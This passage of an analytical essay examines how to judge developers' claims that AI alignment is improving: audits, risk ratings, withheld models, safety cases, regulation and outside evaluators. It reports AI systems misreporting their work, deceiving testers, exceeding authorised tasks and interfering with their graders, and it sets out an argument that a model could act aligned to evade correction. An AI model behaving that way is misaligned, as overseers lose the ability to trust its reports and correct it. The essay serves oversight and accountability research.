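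On a fixed test, misreporting would fall by two-thirds. But someone who always gives the model the hardest work it can manage would see no improvement, and each false report would now cover four times as much work. Both observations would be correct, so anyone claiming progress needs to say whether they are comparing models on the same tasks or on tasks at the limit of each model's ability.

### What Anthropic's audit can detect

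Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the audit in more detail. Anthropic used about 1,600 scenarios, most of them written by hand, and ran each one twice. The investigator model can invent tools and their results, rewind conversations, and give the model under test a real computer in a sandbox. The judge scores every session on several dozen aspects of behaviour. Anthropic warns that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so they are often hard to interpret in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing models.

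The scores are averages, so the same score can describe very different behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the card for an earlier model, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. That average could come from 40% of sessions scoring 2 and the rest scoring 1, which would be reassuring, or from 4.4% of sessions scoring 10 and the rest scoring 1 (0.044 × 9 = 0.4), which would be alarming.

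Only Claude models ran the audit of Opus 5. Two took turns as investigator, and Claude Mythos 5 was the judge. The Mythos Preview audit also used two investigators, and the trends were the same with both. That agreement makes it unlikely that one investigator's quirks produced the result, but it doesn't rule out a blind spot that all Claude models share. Rescoring the saved transcripts with another company's model would be an easy way to check.

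Anthropic took a useful precaution against training towards the test. Apart from exceptions noted in the card, the assessment doesn't reuse tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs from training. But Anthropic still decides both which kinds of misbehaviour to train against and which to look for.

The audit and the evidence from use conflicted on Opus 5's honesty. The audit found that Opus 5 disclosed bad or lazy work much more readily than earlier models. But people who tried it before release complained of overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data, and outside users said it did less than they had asked. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 concluded that the draft understated internal measurements of confident claims that Opus 5 later took back, which seemed more common than usual. It also found that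 the audit barely covered cases where Opus 5 directs other agents and passes on their claims without checking them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, revised the draft, and said it would develop new measures of overconfidence.

These complaints resemble Greenblatt's, though they come from different people using a later model. They show that a problem users notice can persist even as audit scores improve, but they don't show that Opus 5 was worse overall than its predecessors.

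Anthropic's monitoring of internal use seems much more reassuring, but its results are hard to compare with Greenblatt's. Opus 5 seriously misled people about how it had reached an answer in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model). If a task takes 500 completions, that could mean as many as 5% of tasks. A comparison would also have to allow for the difficulty of Greenblatt's tasks and the cases that the monitor missed.

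### Better audit scores and higher risk ratings

Anthropic also rates the risk that misalignment in its models will lead to catastrophic harm. Its audit results improved over most of 2026, but its rating of that risk rose.

| Claude model | Automated audit | Anthropic's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Best so far | Probably the greatest of any model yet |
| Mythos 5 | About level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview | Very low |
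| Opus 5 | Best so far | Very low |
| Opus 5.5 | Best so far | Low |

The audit results didn't improve at every step. Anthropic itself placed Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview.

The ratings can get worse while behaviour improves because they also reflect how much damage a model could do. According to *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic argued that a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, even if it misbehaves less often. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi quotes the full rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

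The change from "very low" to "low" came with Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in which models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. So the rating changed because the company had learned that its earlier evidence was less reliable than it thought, not because Mythos 5.1 had done worse than its predecessor on some test. That discovery also weakens the earlier "very low" ratings.

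The ratings don't independently support the audit either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its overall assessment on eight claims, one of which is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. One of the four arguments for that claim is the company's alignment assessment, so if the audit is wrong, part of the case for a low risk rating fails too. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

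Outsiders have checked some of this. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR says Anthropic changed no conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says the review questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. Reviewers who work only from a developer's report can find flaws in its argument but not incidents that the developer missed.

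METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, examining how far the model could speed up AI research. METR (2026) says its summary doesn't attempt to assess alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions this test immediately before saying that the model got the best audit result to date, so a reader could easily mistake the test for a check on the audit result.

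Anthropic says it broadened its alignment testing for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks, and scenarios modelled on real incidents, which addresses part of Greenblatt's objection. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure across roughly 2,000 scenarios. However, a score on the new set can't be compared with Opus 4's 2025 score unless Anthropic reruns Opus 4 on it.

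The other Opus 5.5 results were more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, when it ran as an agent without its usual safeguards, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model compared, but also refused malicious requests least often.

### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testers saw more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and that the model sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe.

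GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its work than its predecessor but gave up less often, so one of the faults in Greenblatt's account got worse while another improved. A developer that rewards a model for pushing through obstacles may also be teaching it to push through limits that a user has set. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is hard to find the right balance between the two.

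The decision is strong evidence that alignment doesn't improve automatically with each new model, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to report an improvement. It also makes OpenAI's favourable results somewhat more credible, since its tests can evidently produce unfavourable ones. But the public accounts don't include failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the regression was.

Holding back bad models also affects what the public sees. If half of a company's new models were worse aligned than their predecessors and it withheld those, each model it released would still be better aligned than the last. Users would benefit, but the public could learn little from the releases about whether the company knows how to train a better-aligned model.

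Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause and keep using the same base model for later versions. GPT-6.2 followed in November and did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests.

### Evidence from October and November 2026

On 26 October Anthropic filed documents with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the filing says that models, including Anthropic's, have tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate or grade them. AI systems that assess other models have also misbehaved. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in such a filing, so it is probably gloomier than a product launch. But the warning applies directly to an audit in which Claude models judge one another.

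Users also continued to complain. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports a dating company's claim that Claude discarded some members' stated preferences, although staff had told it to keep them, and called the change a bug fix. Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages code. The report is unverified, and the head of the company had asked a Google model a leading question, whether Claude had sabotaged the code. If the logs are accurate, one agent invented a rule and others passed it on. That would be a failure in how agents work together, which the audit barely covered, according to Mythos 5.

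On 30 November HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, partly to raise its alignment standards first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. The delay is evidence of the company's caution, but not new evidence about how existing models behave.

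### Why a falling audit score says little about the hardest problems

Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, agrees with Leike about present models but worries about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". But he argues that the misalignment that researchers have fixed so far was the easy kind, because models wrote their bad reasoning down and people could read it and recognise the behaviour as bad.

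In early 2024 he had described three ways training might produce a dangerously misaligned model. He put the chance of catastrophe from training on text alone at 5–10%, and has since lowered it to 1–5%. He gave 10–15% to later training by reward bringing out a misaligned character, which researchers have seen in forms that are easy to detect. He gave 20–25% to training on long tasks in the real world, which remains his main concern because developers had done little of it.

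His argument about long tasks has four steps:

1. Tasks such as running a business reward a model for gaining resources and influence.
2. With enough of this training, the model becomes an agent that pursues long-term goals of its own.
3. An agent with the wrong goals has a reason to behave well during training, so that developers don't change them.
4. Training then stops correcting the goals, because the behaviour already looks right.

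Each step is uncertain, and no one has shown that any current model has gone through all four. But if the argument is right, a dangerously misaligned model would be about as likely as an aligned one to get a low misbehaviour score in an audit, so the likelihood ratio of a low score is close to 1. Low scores would still be good evidence that overt misbehaviour has become rarer, but almost no evidence about concealed goals.

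Hubinger hopes interpretability can help, because a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in tests without getting better at hiding its thoughts. Leike agrees that alignment research is still "on easy mode", and Transformer quotes Greenblatt as saying much of it breaks down once models are far beyond human ability, so the two sides hardly disagree on this point.

### Combining the evidence

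The table lists the main lines of evidence. The last column gives the faults that could make several of them wrong at once, and any that affect only one.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who produced it | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit scores | Misbehaviour in simulated scenarios | Anthropic | Claude models investigate and judge; the model may recognise the test; the developer also trains against what it finds |
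| Fixed tests | Responses to set prompts | Anthropic | The model may recognise the test; the developer controls training and testing |
| Check on test recognition | How much recognition changes behaviour | Anthropic | The developer controls it; it covers only Claude models |
| Barak's assessment | Several alignment measures | OpenAI researcher | The developer controls most of the data; he gives no figures |
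| Greenblatt's account | Honesty and completeness on hard tasks | Redwood Research | One person's unusual use; no comparable baseline |
| Pilot users' reports | Problems that people notice | Anthropic's staff and outside users | Users miss convincing falsehoods |
| Internal monitoring | Misbehaviour in real use at the company | Anthropic | An AI monitor may share the audit judge's blind spots |
| Risk ratings | Chance of catastrophic harm | Anthropic | They rely partly on the audit and on judgement |
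| GPT-6.1 Astra's results | Deception and exceeding authorised tasks | OpenAI, through the press | The developer controls the tests; no published rates |

Anthropic's audit, fixed tests and monitoring agree, but their agreement adds less than it seems to because they may share a fault. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that these measures would have improved even if models had become no more honest about hard work, their agreement can raise the reader's confidence that models did become more honest from 50% to at most 77%. If the pilot reports on Opus 5 halve the odds of improvement, the maximum falls to about 62%. Other readers may choose different inputs, since these are judgements, but this result is too weak to settle the question.

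The claim about staged misbehaviour has better support, because some evidence from outside the company doesn't use Claude as a judge. In the coding tasks described earlier, programs that checked files and server records found that Claude Opus 4.8 did less damage than Opus 4.6. But another independent benchmark found more misconduct in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.1.

| Claim | Verdict | Observation that would have changed it |
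|---|---|---|
| Claude models misbehaved less in staged scenarios at the end of 2025 than in May 2025 | Holds | The difference disappears when another company's model judges the transcripts, or when researchers suppress test recognition |
| Claude Opus 4.8 did less damage in coding tests than Opus 4.6 | Holds for those tests | Programs find as much damage from the newer model |
| Each new OpenAI model is better aligned than the last | Fails | GPT-6.1 Astra matches or beats its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its task |
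| Newer models are more honest about hard work | Not established | People find fewer false reports from the newer model on the same hard tasks |
| Misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe than a year earlier | Not established, and Anthropic's own ratings point the other way | A method that reliably finds concealed goals finds them in older models but not in newer ones |

The fourth claim would be the easiest to settle. Researchers could give an old and a new Claude model the same difficult projects and have engineers compare each final report with the work itself. If false reports fell from 30% to 15%, testing each model on about 118 projects would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. That would take a lot of skilled labour, but far less than testing for rare catastrophes. A second set of projects, chosen to be equally close to the limit of each model's ability, would address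 Greenblatt's objection to fixed tests.

Greenblatt's forecast is for April 2027. It covers tasks that are as close to the limits of the new models as his earlier tasks were to the limits of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Fewer failures on those earlier tasks therefore wouldn't show whether he was right.

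## Publishing the claim and having it checked

Greenblatt judged Claude on his own projects, while Anthropic used scenarios and logs that he couldn't see. Disputes about progress often take this form because the company that holds the data also sells the product. The developer can reduce this difference in access by publishing enough for outsiders to find mistakes, and a regulator or auditor can reduce it further by asking for whatever the developer left out.

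### What to disclose

A developer who claims progress should publish:

- the tests it planned before seeing any results, the tests it ran, and the reason for each difference
- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and whether customers get the same version
- the judge, its instructions, and its error rate on each model
- the older model, and whether testers reran it or copied its old scores
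- every result that got worse
- what changed in the model, the safeguards and the tests since the last release, with dates

The first and fifth items can take very little space, as in this invented example:

> We planned 40 tests and ran 38, because the other two needed a computer environment that stopped working. The new model did better than the old one on 27 tests and worse on 5, and we found no clear difference on 6. All 38 results follow.

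The five bad results make the other 27 easier to believe. Even if a new model had a 90% chance of showing a gain on each test, it would show gains on all of 20 independent tests only about 12% of the time, so a long list with no declines suggests that the developer selected which results to report.

Publishing the list of tests in advance could reveal sensitive material or help someone train a model to pass them. The developer can instead publish a digital fingerprint of the list, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. After the tests, it publishes the list or shows it to an auditor, who checks that the fingerprint matches. A dishonest developer could prepare fingerprints for several lists and reveal only the list that suits its results, so a single outside body should receive the fingerprint and accept only one per model release.

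A company has more to lose by admitting that a model has got worse when it is selling that model. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI said openly where GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse, but it had already decided not to release that model. OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor is better evidence of candour, because it appeared in the card that accompanied the model's launch.

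### Matching the words to the evidence

Developers tend to describe very different results with the same few phrases. Each of these four wordings needs its own kind of support:

| Wording | What it asserts | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| "It scored better on this test" | A fact about one test | Both models on the same items, with the same judge and settings, and a margin of error |
| "It resisted these attackers for longer" | A fact about the attackers who tried | One team attacking both models in the same weeks, with a time limit set in advance |
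| "It is less likely to take unauthorised actions in coding work" | A prediction about use | A test that resembles the work, monitoring corrected for missed cases, and a check that the new model isn't just hiding more |
| "It is safe for this use" | A level of safety | A stated limit on acceptable harm, and evidence that the model and its safeguards stay under it |

The first three wordings claim that a model has become safer, while the last claims that it is safe enough for a particular use. Either claim can be true without the other. If a use can tolerate one failure in 1,000, a model that improves from 20 failures per 1,000 to 5 is safer but still not safe enough. A model that stays at one failure in 2,000 is safe enough without having improved.

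OpenAI's figures on prompt injection support some claims about safety but not others. GPT-6 Astra withstood a larger share of the attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so "it scored better on this test" is accurate. The figures don't support "it withstands attacks for longer", because they don't measure how long attackers spent. "Less likely to be hijacked" would be fair if the test attacks resembled those that agents meet on real web pages. "Safe" would be a bad description of an agent with access to someone's bank account, since a persistent attacker would still sometimes get through.

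Reports of finding nothing need the same care. "We found no evidence of harmful behaviour" could describe ten attempts or ten million, so it is worth the extra line to write "We saw no failures in 520 attempts, which makes a failure rate above about 0.6% unlikely."

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Developers now write three kinds of document that could support a progress claim, for three different decisions.

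| | System card | Anthropic's risk report | Safety case for training, as OpenAI proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How did this model do on our tests? | How likely is catastrophic harm from our models? | May this training run go ahead? |
| Main reader | The public | The public, with a fuller version for outside reviewers | Senior managers, each with a veto |
| Use for a progress claim | Scores for old and new models, if the tests match | An overall rating that can go up or down | A record of which safeguards the developer had in place |

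A system card provides the most numbers but the least argument. A risk report tries to supply the argument, so outsiders can challenge it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report arguing that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, even though Anthropic had shared additional private material for the review.

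For each major claim, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* addresses three questions: whether the report explains its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR thinks the evidence strongly supports it overall. Separating these questions is useful because each problem has a different remedy. A developer can fix unclear evidence by publishing more and poor reasoning by rewriting the argument, but if the evidence is too weak, the developer may have to give up the claim. METR also published both the original and the updated review, with an appendix on the differences. Developers could do the same when they revise their own cards.

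OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

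The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical part. Developers would:

1. clean the training tasks, so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating
2. track how often the model recognises tests, and stop the run above a set threshold
3. keep automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions there
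4. use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandbox and find gaps
5. store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them
6. monitor the run live, alert a person on call, and pause the run automatically if harm looks close

OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers review the safety case for each frontier training run and that any of them be able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents, and their performance reviews would reflect this. That gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but it could also give them a reason to classify an incident as minor. Having several reviewers would add less protection if they all read the same document and none looked at the data behind it.

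The tamper-proof transcripts may be the most valuable item on the list as evidence of progress, because an auditor could rescore an old model's saved runs years later with a new judge. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't specify what a developer should show before it lets staff or customers use the model. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

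### A proposal for reproducible safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues think the most important safety claims are often the hardest to check, because developers release far less about a red-teaming campaign than about an ordinary benchmark. The most cooperative disclosure they could find was for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published their own evaluations, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

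Their remedy is a rule for NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. It would cover papers that use evidence to argue that a highly capable model is below a danger threshold, has adequate safeguards or is fit for release. A paper that only reported a score would fall outside it. Authors would list every safety claim, with the material needed to evaluate it and the remaining uncertainty. For each claim they would also state which version of the model they tested, in what environment and with which safeguards. Each claim would then belong to one of three tiers:

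- Public: the authors release the prompts, code and scoring rules, so that anyone can rerun the test. The claim gets full weight.
- Controlled: a confidential panel or approved auditors see the material, and readers get a summary with reasons for the redactions. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
- Restricted: nobody outside can see the material. The claim may appear as background, but it can't support a statement that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

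The proposal includes an invented paper with one claim of each type. Its public claim is that special training raised refusals on a published set of harmful requests from 71% to 94%, a gain with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 26.7 points. A panel checks the claim that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts. The paper mentions only as context that 90 days of monitoring suggested no rise in incidents. Readers can quickly tell how much to rely on each statement.

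The controlled tier deals fairly well with the usual objection, that some test material is too dangerous to release, since ethics boards already review confidential patient data in a similar way. A harder objection is that companies don't need a conference, because they publish their own system cards on the day of release. Vishwarupe and colleagues can only reply that companies still want the legitimacy of peer review. Their confidential panel would also start with at most five papers per conference. The tiers are probably more useful as a template for system cards, because a developer could label every claim in its next one by tier without waiting for NeurIPS.

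### What the rules require

By December 2026 the European Union had the strongest powers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model directly or through independent experts, and make a developer restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

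Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a report that sets out the risks, the test results and the reasons for going ahead. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators. These steps are meant to establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable, not whether safety is improving.

The Code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already judged safe. The comparison must meet three conditions. The developer must expect no materially different way for the harm to happen, the new model must score no higher on the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and there must be no known difference between the models that would raise the risk. The new model does not have to be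 safer than the reference model. Because a favourable comparison reduces outside scrutiny, regulators should look at these comparisons especially closely.

Such rules can also let safety decline over successive releases. If each model may be half a point worse than the last and still count as similar, six releases can add up to a three-point decline. The Code limits this by accepting a model as a reference only if it has gone through the full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. A regulator could also ask for every new model to be compared with the same early model.

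California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A specific false claim could break that rule, but "our safest model yet" is probably too vague to break it. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and its main duties begin in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits.

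In the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary.

| Rule | Level of safety or improvement? | Can one test suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Level, with a "no worse" comparison as a shortcut for some duties | No |
| California SB 53 | Level, largely as the developer's own framework defines it | The law names no particular test |
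| New York RAISE Act | Level, on much the same pattern | The law names no particular test |
| Illinois SB 315 | An audit shows one year's position, and improvement only if auditors repeat last year's checks | An audit is broader than a test |
| White House accord | Neither | It sets no test |

Requiring a level of safety makes sense, because if the law required improvement instead, a developer with a dangerous first model could comply more easily than one that had been careful from the start. But a fixed failure rate per task allows more harm as use grows, so regulators also need figures on use.

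One company document may have to comply with several of these laws. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in May for both the Californian and the European rules. According to the framework, OpenAI's risk process covers models that customers use and, "in some cases", models inside the company that might get around oversight. The Hugging Face attack began with models inside the company, so a regulator should ask which cases those are.

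OpenAI has since proposed its own rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from a Greek news site, reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests criteria for how well people can monitor the model. This rule would also require a set level of safety, though the level would rise with the danger.

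The proposal would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published the history of its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". To compare the scores, a regulator would need companies to use the same text and the same program. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and they could agree on the text and program there.

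### How much the companies' own frameworks promise

California's law holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves, so a vague framework is easy to comply with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

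The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who decides. For risk analysis, a good framework first defines the maximum risk the company will accept, then pairs warning signs with required defences. For example, once a model can find unknown security flaws by itself, its safeguards must withstand expert attackers for a set number of hours. If the company can't meet the requirement, it must pause.

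Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the industry on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Best practice across all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides (governance) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

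Three of the findings matter for claims of progress. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and without that definition outsiders can't tell whether a company has since accepted more. Some companies had weakened commitments without logging the changes or giving a clear reason, which makes it hard to tell whether the revisions were sensible. Several measure their risk against their competitors' risk, so the whole industry could become less safe while each company kept its promise.

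Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its own policy, or score badly while behaving carefully. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A rise from 18% to 30% in next year's grades would therefore be evidence that companies had made clearer promises, but not that their models were safer. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. They work at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the standard they graded against.

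### What outside evaluators can see

An outside evaluator can check things that readers can't verify from a published document. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how they monitored those models. In September, Amodei promised to embed evaluators in Anthropic with access like that of employees, and Altman said OpenAI would match this.

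Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe what followed:

| Evaluator and developer | Resources and subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company hardware and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
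| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models could covertly work against their developers | Can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
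| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of models' internal computations | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the September promise, but OpenAI's four agreements don't. thezvi notes that they are short pilots without access to the company's internal chat, and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed call the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may hold a grievance, but they know what the company could have offered. Apollo's terms include a good rule that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how a redaction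 weakens its conclusions.

To check a progress claim, evaluators need the old model, the new model, the old logs and the monitors' detection rates. OpenAI offers Apollo and Transluce "selected" models, so whether they have a proper baseline depends on which models it selects. Evaluators also need time. The comparison of false reports about hard work that the previous section suggested would need about 118 projects for each of two models. If checking one project takes an engineer a day, a team of six would need about eight weeks, which is longer than Transluce's visit but well within Apollo's.

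#### When the developer pays

An evaluator who depends on the developer for income has a reason to judge the developer leniently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic is working with the consultancy Accenture, and readers would need to know what other business the two companies do together. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work to thezvi.

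Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. METR takes no money for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* page says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens to use them. Evaluators need access more than anything else, and the developer can decline to renew it. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

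Financial auditing has the same conflict, because listed companies pay their own auditors. The United States dealt with it partly by creating a public body that inspects the auditors. For AI, a regulator could choose the evaluator and collect the fee from the developer. Until then, an evaluator can at least publish who paid, what it asked to see, what it didn't get, and what the developer removed. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed timely publication, private interviews with staff, and openness about access limits and redactions.

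Very strict independence rules can exclude the people who know the work best. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude reviewers who had worked with the authors within the past five years. The same rule for embedded evaluators would exclude METR from Anthropic, although METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and few others know those reports as well. A better solution would be a team that includes both an experienced evaluator and a newcomer who has no history with the company and can publish separately.

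### Ten questions to ask about a progress claim

| Question | The answer that should worry you |
|---|---|
| What improved, and compared with which earlier model? | "It's our safest model yet" |
| How many tests did you plan, run and publish? | The developer can't give three numbers, or they differ without a reason |
| Which results got worse? | "None", after dozens of tests |
| Did both models face the same items, judge, settings and attackers? | The developer copied the old scores from an earlier card |
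| How many failures did you count for each model? | A handful, or only percentages |
| How does the model behave when it doesn't recognise the test? | The developer reports how often the model recognises tests but hasn't measured the effect |
| What share of real misbehaviour do your monitors catch, for each model? | "We saw very few incidents" |
| Which of your results could one fault have spoiled? | All of them, because one company's models ran and judged every test |
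| What could the outside evaluator not see, and who approved its report? | Nobody says, or the developer had to approve the findings |
| What result would make you withdraw the claim? | The developer can't name one |
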